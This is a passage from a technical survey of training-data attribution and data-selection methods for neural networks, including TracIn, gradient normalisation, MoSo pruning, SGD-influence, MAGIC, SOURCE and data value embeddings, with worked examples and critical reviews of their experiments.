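A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and Pruthi and colleagues offer two ways to shrink it. The first is random projection, with the random matrix scaled so that the dot product of two projected gradients equals, on average, the dot product of the original gradients. They can project the training gradients once, join the results from all checkpoints into one vector per example, and find the top training examples for a new query with a standard nearest-neighbour search.

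In a fully connected layer, each example's weight gradient is the outer product of the layer's inputs a and output gradients g, a structure that K-FAC also uses. The dot product of two examples' gradients is therefore exactly (g·g')(a·a'). With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, computing it this way takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 17 million.

The second way is to use only the last layer's gradients, which is fast but misses any information in the earlier layers. The ImageNet demonstration used both shortcuts with three checkpoints, reducing each last-layer gradient of a ResNet-50 to 1,472 numbers.

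### The original experiments

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn mainly on finding wrong labels. They trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, then relabeled 10% of the training images with the incorrect class to which the model gave the highest probability. Training again on the corrupted data lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%, although the network fitted 99.6% of its training labels. They then ranked the images by self-influence and counted how many wrong labels appeared near the top.

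TracInCP, with a checkpoint every 30 passes over the data, found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the ranking. Influence functions found less than 50%, as did the representer point method, which expresses the last layer's output as a weighted sum over training examples. Correcting the labels TracIn found also improved test accuracy the most. Weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results. Different checkpoints found different errors, with more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th pass and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th.

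Influence functions were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they used only the final parameters, where memorised labels leave small gradients. Pruthi and colleagues also restricted them to the last layer because the full Hessian was too large, but TracIn used only the last layer too. TracIn's advantage may therefore come from using earlier checkpoints rather than from a better definition of influence.

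On MNIST, the network had 240,000 parameters, few enough to apply both methods to all layers. TracIn again found more wrong labels, and the step-by-step version did slightly better than TracInCP. But the approximation of the inverse Hessian sometimes failed to converge and gave noisy scores, so the test doesn't show how well influence functions would have done with an accurate inverse.

The task also tests only part of the method. When the query is the training example itself, the score becomes Σᵢ ηᵢ‖∇ℓ(z; θᵢ)‖², a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. The experiment therefore shows that mislabelled images have large gradients during training. It does not test whether agreement between two different examples' gradients is meaningful. The comparison did not include a simple ranking by average loss over the same checkpoints.

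Pruthi and colleagues separately tested the first-order, or straight-line, approximation. For 100 MNIST test images, they compared the estimated effect of each training step with the actual change in loss and found a correlation of 0.978. This supports the approximation for whole batches in a network trained with small steps. The test did not check how the formula divides credit within a batch, and none of these experiments removed individual examples and retrained to see whether the scores predicted the result.

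### Training with Adam

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers keep running averages of past gradients (m) and of their squares (v), and move the parameters by −η m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, dividing by √v + ε cancels the size of the gradient. In the four-number example with a learning rate of ½, Adam therefore moves θ from 0 to ½ whether or not the data includes the 10, but the usual formula still gives the 10 a score of +2.5 for that step.

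Pruthi and colleagues expected the TracInCP formula to stay the same for other optimisers, and used it on a house-price model they had trained with Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) instead replaces the training gradient in the first-order score with Adam's rescaled step. That step is hard to divide among the examples. Deng, Hu and colleagues explain in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) that Adam's v term depends on squared gradients, so the step is no longer a simple sum of one contribution per example. They studied a related method that carries each change through later steps, and matching its formula to AdamW improved its predictions in every setting they tested.

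### Examples with large gradients

A dot product multiplies the lengths of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. Gradient lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set, so an example with an unusually long gradient may rank near the top for almost every query. Pruthi and colleagues met this problem in their demonstrations, where training examples that the model misclassified were strong proponents or opponents of many different queries. They filtered these examples out before showing the most influential texts and ImageNet images. Among the remaining images, the opponents of a church were castles, which is informative, but the opponents of a chameleon included broccoli as well as a related lizard.

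Suppose a query has the gradient (0, 1). A training example with gradient (10, 1) gets a dot product of 1, and one with gradient (0, 0.5) gets 0.5, although only the second gradient points in the same direction as the query's. Cosine similarity reverses this ranking, giving the first example about 0.1 and the second 1.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, showed how the same bias makes estimators miss important examples that the model learns easily. They trained networks to tell 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and airplanes apart, and added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST with the label "airplane". Without the added zeros, the networks classified test zeros as frogs or airplanes at close to chance. With them, the networks classified every test zero as an airplane, so the 150 zeros determined those predictions.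 TracInCP came closest to detecting this, but none of the standard estimators consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential examples for a test zero. The networks learned the zeros so easily that the zeros' losses and gradients were often orders of magnitude smaller than those of the photographs.

Their remedy is to scale every gradient to length 1 before taking the dot product. Applied to TracInCP, this gives GAS, short for gradient aggregated similarity:

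GAS(z, z') = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(z; θᵢ), ∇ℓ(z'; θᵢ)).

Scaling the query's gradient also matters, because otherwise the checkpoints where the query has a high loss dominate the sum. After the change, all the estimators consistently placed zeros in the top five, and GAS did best. A further version scales each layer separately. In one network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length.

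Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested the idea by retraining on ordinary data. For one CIFAR-10 test image at a time, they removed the training images with the highest scores, retrained 20 networks and counted how many misclassified the test image. The normalised scores did at least as well as the originals at every removal fraction. This is stronger evidence than the search for wrong labels, though it measures the effect of removing groups of images rather than each image individually.

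Other evidence for normalisation comes from testing whether the top examples look relevant. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) checked whether the highest-scoring training example had the same class as the model's prediction for the query. The dot product of final gradients scored 0.701 out of 1, and the cosine scored 0.996. Users may find examples from the predicted class more convincing, but the test doesn't measure what the model would do if trained without the example.

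Normalisation also discards information, because large gradients move the model further. In the four-number example, where a gradient has only one entry, every nonzero cosine is +1 or −1, so at θ = 4 the 1, the 2 and the 3 all get the same score. Pruthi and colleagues used self-influence to find wrong labels, but the normalised version is useless for any model because the cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1.

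Cosine scores can still find wrong labels if the queries are other examples. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) tested this on small training sets for detecting offensive language, with 30% of the labels flipped. The method repeatedly retrains the model, collects the three most influential training examples for each error the model makes on correctly labelled validation data, and flips the labels of the 20 that come up most often. Prompt tuning leaves the language model fixed and trains only a few thousand numbers added to its input, so the gradients needed no compression. For the 11-billion-parameter T5 XXL on the standard dataset, 53% of the selected examples had wrong labels. The flipped labels had lowered average precision on test data from 0.97 to 0.45, and the procedure raised it to 0.76.

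The benefit varies by task. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) found almost no difference between the dot product and the cosine for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses gradient agreement to reward one model for proposing problems that help train another. In two runs with the same random seed, the dot product led at first, but the cosine overtook it around step 160. Over the final quarter, the cosine run led by 2.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of problems and 3.0 on unfamiliar ones. With only one seed, a gap of that size could be chance.

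## MoSo, which scores an example by its effect on the rest of the training set

TracIn needs a query, and MoSo uses the rest of the training set as that query. Each example therefore gets a single score, and engineers can discard the lowest-scoring examples before they train the final model. Tan and colleagues designed MoSo because many pruning methods keep the examples that are hardest for a model to fit, and wrongly labelled examples are also hard to fit. They expected MoSo to distinguish hard but correctly labelled examples from wrongly labelled ones, since a correct example should help the model fit the other data and a wrong label should hinder it.

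### The definition and the estimator

In symbols, with L₋ for the average loss on the examples other than z and θ₋z for the parameters trained without z, the MoSo score is

M(z) = L₋(θ₋z) − L₋(θ).

Instead of retraining once per example, Tan and colleagues estimate all the scores from a single run of T steps:

M̂(z) = (1/n) Σₜ ηₜ ∇L₋(θₜ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z; θₜ).

An example scores well if its gradient points in a similar direction to the average gradient of the other training examples. A photograph of a cat labelled "cat" usually pushes the parameters in the same direction as other cat photographs do, while the same photograph labelled "truck" pushes them in an opposing direction.

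This is exactly the TracIn score for a full-batch run with the remaining training set as the query. The derivation starts from a different place, though, because it compares two runs, one with z and one without. The proof, in *Supplementary Material for MoSo* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), goes as follows:

1. Both runs start from the same parameters, so the gap between their losses on the other examples starts at zero. The final gap is the sum of its changes over the T steps.
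2. A straight-line approximation gives the change in each run's loss at each step.
3. Nobody has computed the gradients of the run without z. The proof replaces them with the full run's gradients minus z's share. Most terms then cancel, leaving ηₜ∇L₋(θₜ)ᵀ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)/n for each step.

Step 3 assumes the two runs have the same parameters throughout, although they diverge from the first training step. The estimator therefore shares TracIn's main flaw of counting the effect of each update in full, even if later updates undo it.

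The proof also removes z without giving the other examples more weight, so the run without z takes slightly shorter steps. This resembles training for a fixed number of passes over the data, where a smaller dataset means fewer steps. If the number of steps is fixed instead, the first step contributes (η/n)∇L₋ᵀ(∇ℓ(z) − ∇L₋). The extra −∇L₋ term is nearly the same for every example in a large dataset, so it hardly affects the ranking, but it lowers all the scores. A positive estimate without it therefore doesn't show that an example helps.

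### The pruning algorithm

To prune a dataset, the method

1. splits the data into equal parts, one per processor, or keeps it whole if there is only one processor;
2. trains a surrogate model, used only for scoring, on each part from random starting parameters;
3. picks a few training steps at random and, at each one, takes the dot product of every example's gradient with the average gradient of the others in its part;
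4. multiplies each product by the learning rate at that step and averages over the chosen steps;
5. merges the scores from all parts and discards the lowest-scoring share of the examples.

Step 4 leaves out the factor T/n that would turn the average into M̂. This doesn't change the ranking within a part, but the scores no longer estimate a change in loss.

In the experiments, the surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained for 50 passes over the data, and the scores used ten randomly chosen steps. Full training on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small images in 100 classes, takes 200 passes. If computing gradients at each of the ten steps takes about as long as a training pass, selection takes the equivalent of 60 passes. Selecting 80% of the data and training on it for 200 passes then takes the equivalent of 220 full passes, more than training on everything. Selecting and training on 20% takes the equivalent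 of 100. MoSo therefore saves computation only if it removes much of the data or if the selected data is used to train several models. Splitting the data reduces the elapsed time but not the total computation.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, tested this trade-off for other selection methods. They compared strategies on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet under 16 time budgets, each covering both selection and training. Either random sampling or training on all the data did best under every budget. They did not test MoSo, but it also takes time to select examples before training.

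### What the score becomes at the minimum

The proof assumes that both runs reach the minimum of their own training loss. As we saw earlier, no exact score can be positive in that case. Tan and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

We can also work out how negative the scores are. Write g for the gradient of z at θ. At the minimum, the gradients of all n examples add up to zero, so the average gradient of the others is −g/(n − 1). If L₋ is close to a parabola with Hessian H₋, its minimum lies ½∇L₋ᵀH₋⁻¹∇L₋ below its value at θ. Substituting the gradient gives

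M(z) ≈ −½ gᵀH₋⁻¹g / (n − 1)².

In the four-number example, this formula gives the exact scores because the loss is a parabola. For instance, the number 10 has a gradient of −6 and a score of −36/18 = −2.

For a large dataset, this is close to the influence formula's estimate of self-influence, multiplied by −1/(2n). Exact MoSo scores at the minimum therefore rank examples in almost the reverse order of self-influence. Discarding the examples with the lowest scores removes those with the highest self-influence, including rare but correct examples as well as mislabeled ones. With 50,000 examples, a self-influence of 1 corresponds to a MoSo score of only −0.00001.

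The estimator behaves differently because it includes steps from before the minimum. The table uses the TracIn section's run, which starts at θ = 0. Each exact score after three steps comes from retraining for three steps without the number being scored.

| Number | Estimate over three steps | Exact score after three steps | Exact score at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.250 | −0.930 | −0.500 |
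| 2 | +0.958 | −0.510 | −0.222 |
| 3 | +1.917 | −0.201 | −0.056 |
| 10 | +1.625 | −1.094 | −2.000 |

The estimate for the 10 equals its TracIn score for the query 2, because 2 is the mean of the other three numbers, so the loss on it has the same gradient as their average loss. Both sets of exact scores rank the 10 last, but the estimator ranks it second because its gradient at θ = 0 points in the same direction as the others' and is larger. If we had to discard one number, we would discard the 1 based on the estimates but the 10 based on the exact scores.

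At the minimum, each further step adds −η‖g‖²/(n(n − 1)) to the estimate. Every example's gradient then points opposite to the average gradient of the others, because the gradients sum to zero. The signal MoSo uses to identify representative examples therefore comes from the steps before training reaches the minimum.

### The error bound

Tan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference between the estimate and the exact score. Suppose the learning rate is a constant η, no gradient is longer than c, and the loss changes by at most K per unit of movement in the parameters. The bound is then of order

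(Kη + 1)cT + ηc²T.

The estimate is a sum of T terms, each at most ηc²/n in size, so its size is at most ηc²T/n. The last term of the bound alone is n times that limit, or 50,000 times for CIFAR-100. A method that gave every example a score of zero would satisfy essentially the same bound, so the theorem guarantees very little about the estimator's accuracy. The bound is this loose because the proof limits the difference between two similar quantities by the sum of their sizes, which ignores their similarity.

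The bound grows with T, and Tan and colleagues give this as a reason to train the surrogate for only a few passes. They also tested longer surrogate training on CIFAR-100, discarding 20% of the data:

| Passes over the data | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final model (%) | 75.76 | 76.41 | 76.19 | 76.58 |

The MoSo paper describes the small gain from 50 to 200 passes as consistent with the bound, because the approximation error grows with training time. But all three longer runs gave better results than the shortest one, so the experiment gives no evidence that longer training harms the selection. A longer run still includes the early steps, and if the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does, the late steps have little weight. The gain may not justify training the surrogate four times as long.

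### The original pruning experiments

The main tests used CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 images in 200 classes) and ImageNet-1K. Tan and colleagues discarded between 20% and 80% of each dataset and trained a ResNet-50 on the rest. They compared MoSo with random selection and several other methods:

- EL2N keeps examples with large prediction errors, averaged over several networks.
- GraNd keeps examples with large gradients.
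- Forgetting keeps examples that the model repeatedly learns and then gets wrong again.
- Herding chooses examples whose average features match those of the full data.
- Moderate keeps examples whose scores are near the median.
- OPT uses influence functions to find a set of examples whose removal should change the model little.
- SSP measures how far examples are from typical ones, using features learned without labels.

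MoSo beat most of these methods, and its lead was clearest on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet after 70% or 80% of the data had been pruned. Under heavy pruning on CIFAR-100, MoSo did at least as well as random selection, while EL2N did worse. Tan and colleagues describe the ImageNet-1K results as satisfactory across pruning rates, but that comparison leaves out OPT. Scores computed with a ResNet-50 also worked for selecting data to train two other architectures, SENet and EfficientNet-B0, where MoSo matched or beat SSP and OPT.

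To check whether pruning harmed particular classes, they compared class accuracies on CIFAR-100 before and after discarding 80% of the data. The rank correlation was 0.913, and they concluded that no class gained or lost much. But a rank correlation cannot show this, because a weak class could lose most of its accuracy and keep its rank. The reported p-value of 0.0295 is also far too high for a correlation that strong across 100 classes, so at least one figure is probably wrong or describes fewer classes.

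The label-noise test is the most relevant to the original motivation. Tan and colleagues replaced 20% of the labels at random, then pruned and trained as before. MoSo, Herding and Moderate did much better than the other methods, which included Forgetting and GraNd. In the paper's introduction, they describe MoSo as the best on average in this test, but in the results section they report that it was less than one percentage point behind Herding.

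### Which parts of the method matter

One experiment on CIFAR-100 compared full MoSo with a reduced version that used only gradients from the surrogate's last pass over the data. The full version gave better accuracy across the pruning rates, which supports using the whole run. Tan and colleagues describe the reduced version as equivalent to ranking by gradient length. But at an exact minimum, the formula gives minus the squared gradient length, so it keeps the examples with the smallest gradients, whereas GraNd keeps those with the largest. The reduced version's lower accuracy therefore isn't evidence against GraNd.

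Sampling fewer steps lowered the average accuracy and made it vary more between runs, as one would expect from a noisier average.

Splitting the dataset had a more surprising effect. With 20% of CIFAR-100 discarded, accuracy rose with the number of parts:

| Number of parts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final model (%) | 74.35 | 75.11 | 75.76 | 75.81 |

Tan and colleagues suggest that a single example's effect is easier to detect in a small dataset than in a large one. That holds for exact retraining, where the effect shrinks as n grows. But their scoring algorithm leaves out the factor T/n, and agreement with an average gradient does not become harder to measure simply because the average covers more examples. Another possible reason is that a surrogate trained on a tenth of the data for 50 passes takes only a tenth as many steps, so its gradients may come from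 an earlier stage of learning. The better results from longer surrogate training make this less likely, though that test changed the number of passes and not the amount of data. Neither table shows variation between runs, so the difference of 0.05 between five and ten parts may be due to chance.

### Later tests against random selection

*A CLIP-Powered Framework for Robust and Generalizable Data Selection* (2024) introduces a competing method and includes MoSo among its baselines. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Training on all the data gave 96.12%.

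| Share of data kept | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoSo | 83.33 | 89.17 | 92.47 | 94.69 | 95.50 | 95.93 | 96.26 |
| Random | 84.12 | 90.34 | 92.71 | 94.43 | 95.02 | 95.55 | 95.89 |

MoSo did slightly better than random selection when most of the data was kept and slightly worse when little was kept. The original paper reported MoSo's clearest advantage under heavy pruning, though on different datasets. A preference for typical examples could explain the newer result, because a small subset would then contain many similar images and too little variety.

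Results on Tiny-ImageNet depended on the final model. With 70% of the data, VGG-16 reached 50.47% accuracy using MoSo and 47.39% using random selection, but the random result varied by 2.72 points between runs. With DenseNet-121, MoSo did worse than random selection at all three shares of the data tested, by 0.28 to 1.03 points.

The same paper repeated the label-noise test and counted the wrong labels that each method kept. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels corrupted and a fifth of the data kept, 7.8% of the labels in MoSo's selection were wrong. MoSo did filter out noise, but the final model's accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 34.5% for random selection. Herding reached 42.3% although 35% of its labels were wrong. So removing wrong labels is not enough if the remaining examples are a poor sample of the task. On Tiny-ImageNet with the same noise rate, MoSo beat random selection by about four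 points.

On four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, MoSo took 2.21 hours to select examples from CIFAR-10 and 3.17 hours from Tiny-ImageNet, while Moderate took 0.75 and 1.50 hours. Tan and colleagues had found MoSo faster than Moderate, but they used CIFAR-100 and eight V100 GPUs.

MoSo did better in a transfer test in *RL-Selector* (2025), which also repeats some of the Tiny-ImageNet results. In this test, a ResNet-50 trained on part of CIFAR-100 was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. MoSo gave the highest accuracy of the nine earlier methods both when 60% of the data remained (90.73%) and when 90% remained (92.23%). It led the next-best earlier method by only about 0.3 and 0.2 points, and the comparison didn't include random selection.

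The original group later ran a closely related test. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, mainly present a newer estimator, Diff-In, but they also select data with TracIn scores computed on the training loss. Those scores are almost the same as MoSo's. The table shows the accuracy of the TracIn selection minus that of random selection, in percentage points:

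| Share of data kept | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | +0.2 | +4.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | +0.2 | −0.9 | +0.9 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | −0.3 | −1.5 | +2.6 | +1.1 | +0.7 |

The scores beat random selection in eight of the 15 comparisons, often by less than a point. On CIFAR-100, the gain was large at 30% but not at the neighbouring shares. MoSo's own results on CIFAR-100 improved when the dataset was split, so splitting might also have improved these results.

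In 2023, Tan and colleagues named two main limits of MoSo. It assumes that useful information outweighs noise, since otherwise the average gradient is a bad guide, and they had tested it only on classification. The 2025 study addresses the second limit by applying the same kind of TracIn score to 12 million image–text pairs from the web. Tan and colleagues trained a model on the selected pairs to match images with text, then tested it on classification tasks without further training. When they kept 10% to 60% of the pairs, selecting by score improved accuracy by 5.0 to 6.6 points over random selection. The gain was much larger and steadier than on the curated image datasets, perhaps because web data contains more pairs worth discarding. However, simply ranking the pairs by a pretrained CLIP model's score for how well the text matched the image worked about equally well, with differences of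 at most 0.6 points.

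## Methods that follow a change through the rest of training

TracIn counts the effect of each training step in full, although every later step alters it. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) introduced SGD-influence, an estimator that accounts for these later changes. It uses unrolling to follow the effect of removing an example through every remaining step to the final parameters.

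### Deriving SGD-influence

Suppose training uses example z at step s, in a batch of b examples. We compare the real run with one that leaves z out of that batch but is otherwise identical.

1. Leaving out z changes the parameters after step s by (ηₛ/b)∇ℓ(z; θₛ). The other examples in the batch keep their weight of 1/b.
2. At each later step t, both runs use the same batch. If the gap between their parameters is Δ, their gradients differ by about HₜΔ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch.
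3. The step therefore changes the gap from Δ to about (I − ηₜHₜ)Δ, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Repeating this to the end of training gives

Δ_T ≈ [Πₜ (I − ηₜHₜ)] (ηₛ/b) ∇ℓ(z; θₛ),

with one factor for every step after s. If training uses z several times, we add up one such term for each use. The estimated influence on a query is the dot product of the total with the query's gradient at the final parameters.

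In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50 steps leave 0.5% of the gap if h is 1 and 95% if h is 0.01. If h is −1, the gap grows by a factor of 117. Later training thus erases changes in directions where the curvature is high, preserves them where it is near zero, and magnifies them where it is negative.

TracIn leaves out all these factors and uses the query's gradient at each step instead of at the end of training.

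### The four-number run with the factors restored

In the running example, the Hessian is 1 and the learning rate is ½, so every factor is ½. To estimate the effect of removing the 10 from the whole run, we halve the previous total at each step and add ⅛ of the current gradient for the 10. The total is −1.25 after the first step. The second step halves it to −0.625 and adds −1, giving −1.625.

The exact values come from rerunning training without the 10 while the other three numbers keep their weight of ¼:

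| Steps | Estimated shift in θ | Exact shift | Estimated influence on the query 2 | Exact influence | TracIn total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.250 | −1.250 | 0 | +0.781 | +2.500 |
| 2 | −1.625 | −1.781 | −1.625 | −0.195 | +2.500 |
| 3 | −1.688 | −1.988 | −2.531 | −1.006 | +1.625 |
| 4 | −1.656 | −2.055 | −2.898 | −1.485 | +0.406 |
| 6 | −1.570 | −2.057 | −3.042 | −1.870 | −2.396 |
| 100 | −1.500 | −2.000 | −3.000 | −2.000 | −143.3 |

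Near the minimum, each step halves the total shift and adds −0.75, so the shift settles at −1.5. Multiplying this by the query's gradient of 2 gives −3. The influence function gives the same two values, and they don't change with further training.

This agreement is expected because, if the curvature stays at H and the learning rate is small enough, the sum η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …] approaches H⁻¹. LiSSA adds up the same series using the Hessian at the final parameters, while SGD-influence uses the Hessians and gradients from the actual training run.

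The estimate of −1.5 differs from the true shift of −2 because, like the influence formula, it leaves out the 10's share of the curvature. With the correct factor, 1 − ½ × ¾ = 0.625, the total would settle at −2.

Unrolling also changes the scores of duplicates. In the earlier run with two copies of the number 2, idealised TracIn gave the first copy a higher score. But if that run stops after two steps, skipping either step leaves θ at 1 instead of 1.5, which raises the loss by 0.375. SGD-influence gives both copies the same score, +0.25, which is too low because it ignores the curvature of the query's loss.

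### Cost and accuracy of SGD-influence

Hara and colleagues avoid multiplying large matrices by working backwards through training. They start with the query's gradient at the final parameters and call it u. At each earlier step, they take the dot product of u with the gradient of every example in the batch, then replace u with u − ηₜHₜu. This takes one Hessian-vector product per step, and one pass back through the training steps scores the whole training set for one query.

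The method has to store the parameters from every step. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, 10,000 steps would fill 40 terabytes. A new query also requires another pass through the whole run.

To test the estimates, they trained models on 200 examples at a time and reran training without each example, keeping the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed. The models were logistic regressions and networks with two layers of eight units. The table shows Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of examples are in the right order, averaged over 100 random samples:

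| Dataset | Logistic regression, SGD-influence | Logistic regression, influence function | Network, SGD-influence | Network, influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20Newsgroups (text) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST (1s and 7s) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence did better in every case, partly because the test measured changes to one particular run, and the influence function does not account for the order of the data. But the accuracy of SGD-influence still fell sharply on two of the three datasets when the model was a neural network, even though the networks trained for only 100 steps.

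The theoretical error bounds give little evidence that the estimates are accurate. For strongly convex losses, the bound is larger than the largest possible true effect, so an estimate of zero would also satisfy it. For other losses, the bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even with a learning rate that shrinks as the run gets longer.

Hara and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation because it retraces only the last pass over the data. Removing the images that either version identified as harmful from MNIST and CIFAR-10 significantly lowered test error, by similar amounts. However, in the main test they trained on all the data for 19 passes and left out the chosen images only in the 20th. This suits a version that retraces only the last pass, and doesn't show how well the method would predict the effect of removing images from the start.

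### MAGIC and exact derivatives

For plain gradient descent, SGD-influence is the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to an example's weight, apart from the sign. *MAGIC* extends this calculation to other optimisers. It treats the whole training run as one function and includes the optimiser's running averages in the state that each step passes to the next. The REPLAY algorithm then goes backwards through the run, reloading each state and batch and adding up the effect of each example's weight.

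REPLAY saves only some of the states and recomputes the others when it needs them. For a run of T steps, the number of saved states grows with log T, so a run twice as long needs only slightly more memory. The computation grows with T log T, and in practice one query takes three to five times as much computation as training. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a query takes 15 minutes on one A100 processor. EK-FAC was 20 to 100 times slower for a single query, but it can reuse most of its work for further queries, while MAGIC has to repeat the backward pass for each one. At that rate, 1,000 queries would take MAGIC more than ten days.

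The main tests removed a random 1% of the training data and retrained the model with the same starting parameters and data order. For the ResNet-9, the rank correlation between MAGIC's predicted losses and the actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method tested. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes, while EK-FAC's predictions were off by orders of magnitude.

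This comparison favours MAGIC because the earlier methods predict the average over many possible runs, and even a perfect prediction of that average would miss effects specific to one run. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds would give the average effect, but each seed would need its own training run and backward pass.

Even an exact derivative only approximates the effect of removing data. In the four-number example, MAGIC would give −3 for the 10, because it too approximates a curve with a straight line. In the experiments, the correlations fell as the share of removed data rose from 1% to 20%.

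Straight-line predictions also need training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training set-ups are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out any influence that examples had during those steps.

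*MathaMAGICal* likewise found that MAGIC's accuracy depended on the training set-up. It also found that the quantity REPLAY carries backwards can overflow during a full run because nothing rescales it. If that quantity grew by 10% at each step, it would exceed the largest standard 32-bit floating-point number in under 1,000 steps. The high correlations that *MathaMAGICal* reports for windows of 100 steps are therefore weak evidence that the method would work over a full pretraining run.

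*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on MAGIC to recover the influences on many queries together, which would address its main cost.

### SOURCE and a run divided into segments

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, which reduces the storage by dividing the training run into a few segments. SOURCE assumes that, within each segment, the gradients and curvature vary randomly and independently of each other around fixed averages. A long product of different factors within a segment then becomes a power of one average factor.

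For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, average Hessian H̄ and average gradient ḡ for example z, adding up the series gives a parameter change of about

(1/n) [I − exp(−ηKH̄)] H̄⁻¹ ḡ.

Each later segment multiplies the change by its own matrix exponential, exp(−ηKH̄), which applies eˣ to each eigenvalue of −ηKH̄. Wang and colleagues note that SOURCE computes these exponentials with EK-FAC's eigenvectors.

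In the four-number run, the first three gradients for the 10 average −8.33. Treating these steps as one segment gives a shift of −1.62, close to the −1.69 from full unrolling.

The formula also shows how the length of training limits an example's effect. The influence function multiplies the gradient in each direction by 1/h, where h is the curvature, so a curvature of 0.001 gives a factor of 1,000. If ηK is 100, SOURCE multiplies it by only 95, because the run is too short to move further in such a flat direction. In a direction with curvature 1, both methods multiply by 1. SOURCE therefore works like damping, but the learning rate and the number of steps set its strength.

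Bae and colleagues use six checkpoints instead of the parameters from every step. They still estimate gradients and curvature for each segment of training, so the method takes more computation than applying EK-FAC once to the final model, but it can handle models that have not converged and models trained in stages. If a model trains first on one dataset and then on another, an influence function computed on both together assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both. This is often false because the second stage can undo some of what the model learned in the first.

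SOURCE is designed to predict the average output over random starting parameters and data orders. In tests on regression, image classification and language tasks, it predicted the effect of removing groups of examples better than earlier methods did. The improvement was clearest for models that had not converged or were trained in several stages. SOURCE was also better at finding training examples whose removal would change a correct prediction.

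### An embedding for every training example

SGD-influence and MAGIC propagate the query's gradient backwards through training, so they have to repeat this computation for every query. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* instead applies the product of factors to the training example's gradient and stores the result, called a data value embedding (DVEmb). The influence on any later query is then the dot product of this embedding and the query's gradient at the end of training.

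The paper avoids computing the factors directly by approximating each Hessian with products of training gradients. It defines each step as the sum of its batch's gradients, with no division by b. Working backwards from the last step, the embedding e(z) of an example used at step s is

e(z) = ηₛ∇ℓ(z; θₛ) − ηₛ Σ [∇ℓ(y; θₜ)ᵀ∇ℓ(z; θₛ)] e(y),

summed over every example y that training uses at a later step t. The more the gradients of later examples resemble that of z, the more they reduce its influence. For instance, an early text about quantum computing has less influence on the final model if many similar texts follow it.

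This approximation is the empirical Fisher, although the paper calls it Gauss–Newton. In the four-number example, it is 12.5 instead of 1, so each factor would be −5.25 instead of ½, and the estimate would alternate in sign and grow in size with each factor. The approximation is more reasonable for a classifier whose predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the labels.

Storage is the main difficulty, because an embedding has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model with 410 million parameters, the embeddings for a million examples would take 1.6 petabytes. The paper therefore compresses the gradients with random projections and computes embeddings for several checkpoints in parallel.

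The scores can also be used to find when in training the examples matter most. For Pythia-410M, a language model trained on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile, average influence on the final model was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for much of the run, and gradually rose again towards the end. The late rise is expected from the product, since the last examples have few later steps to weaken their effect.

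### Adding up differences between steps

Diff-In, which Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows the gap between the runs with and without z. The gap starts at zero, so its final size is the sum of its changes over all the steps. They approximate the change at step t by

−Σₖ [(ηₜηₖ)²/n] [Hₖ∇ℓ(z; θₖ) + ∇²ℓ(z; θₖ)Gₖ], summed over all steps k up to t,

where Gₖ is the batch's gradient. Finite differences of gradients give both products.

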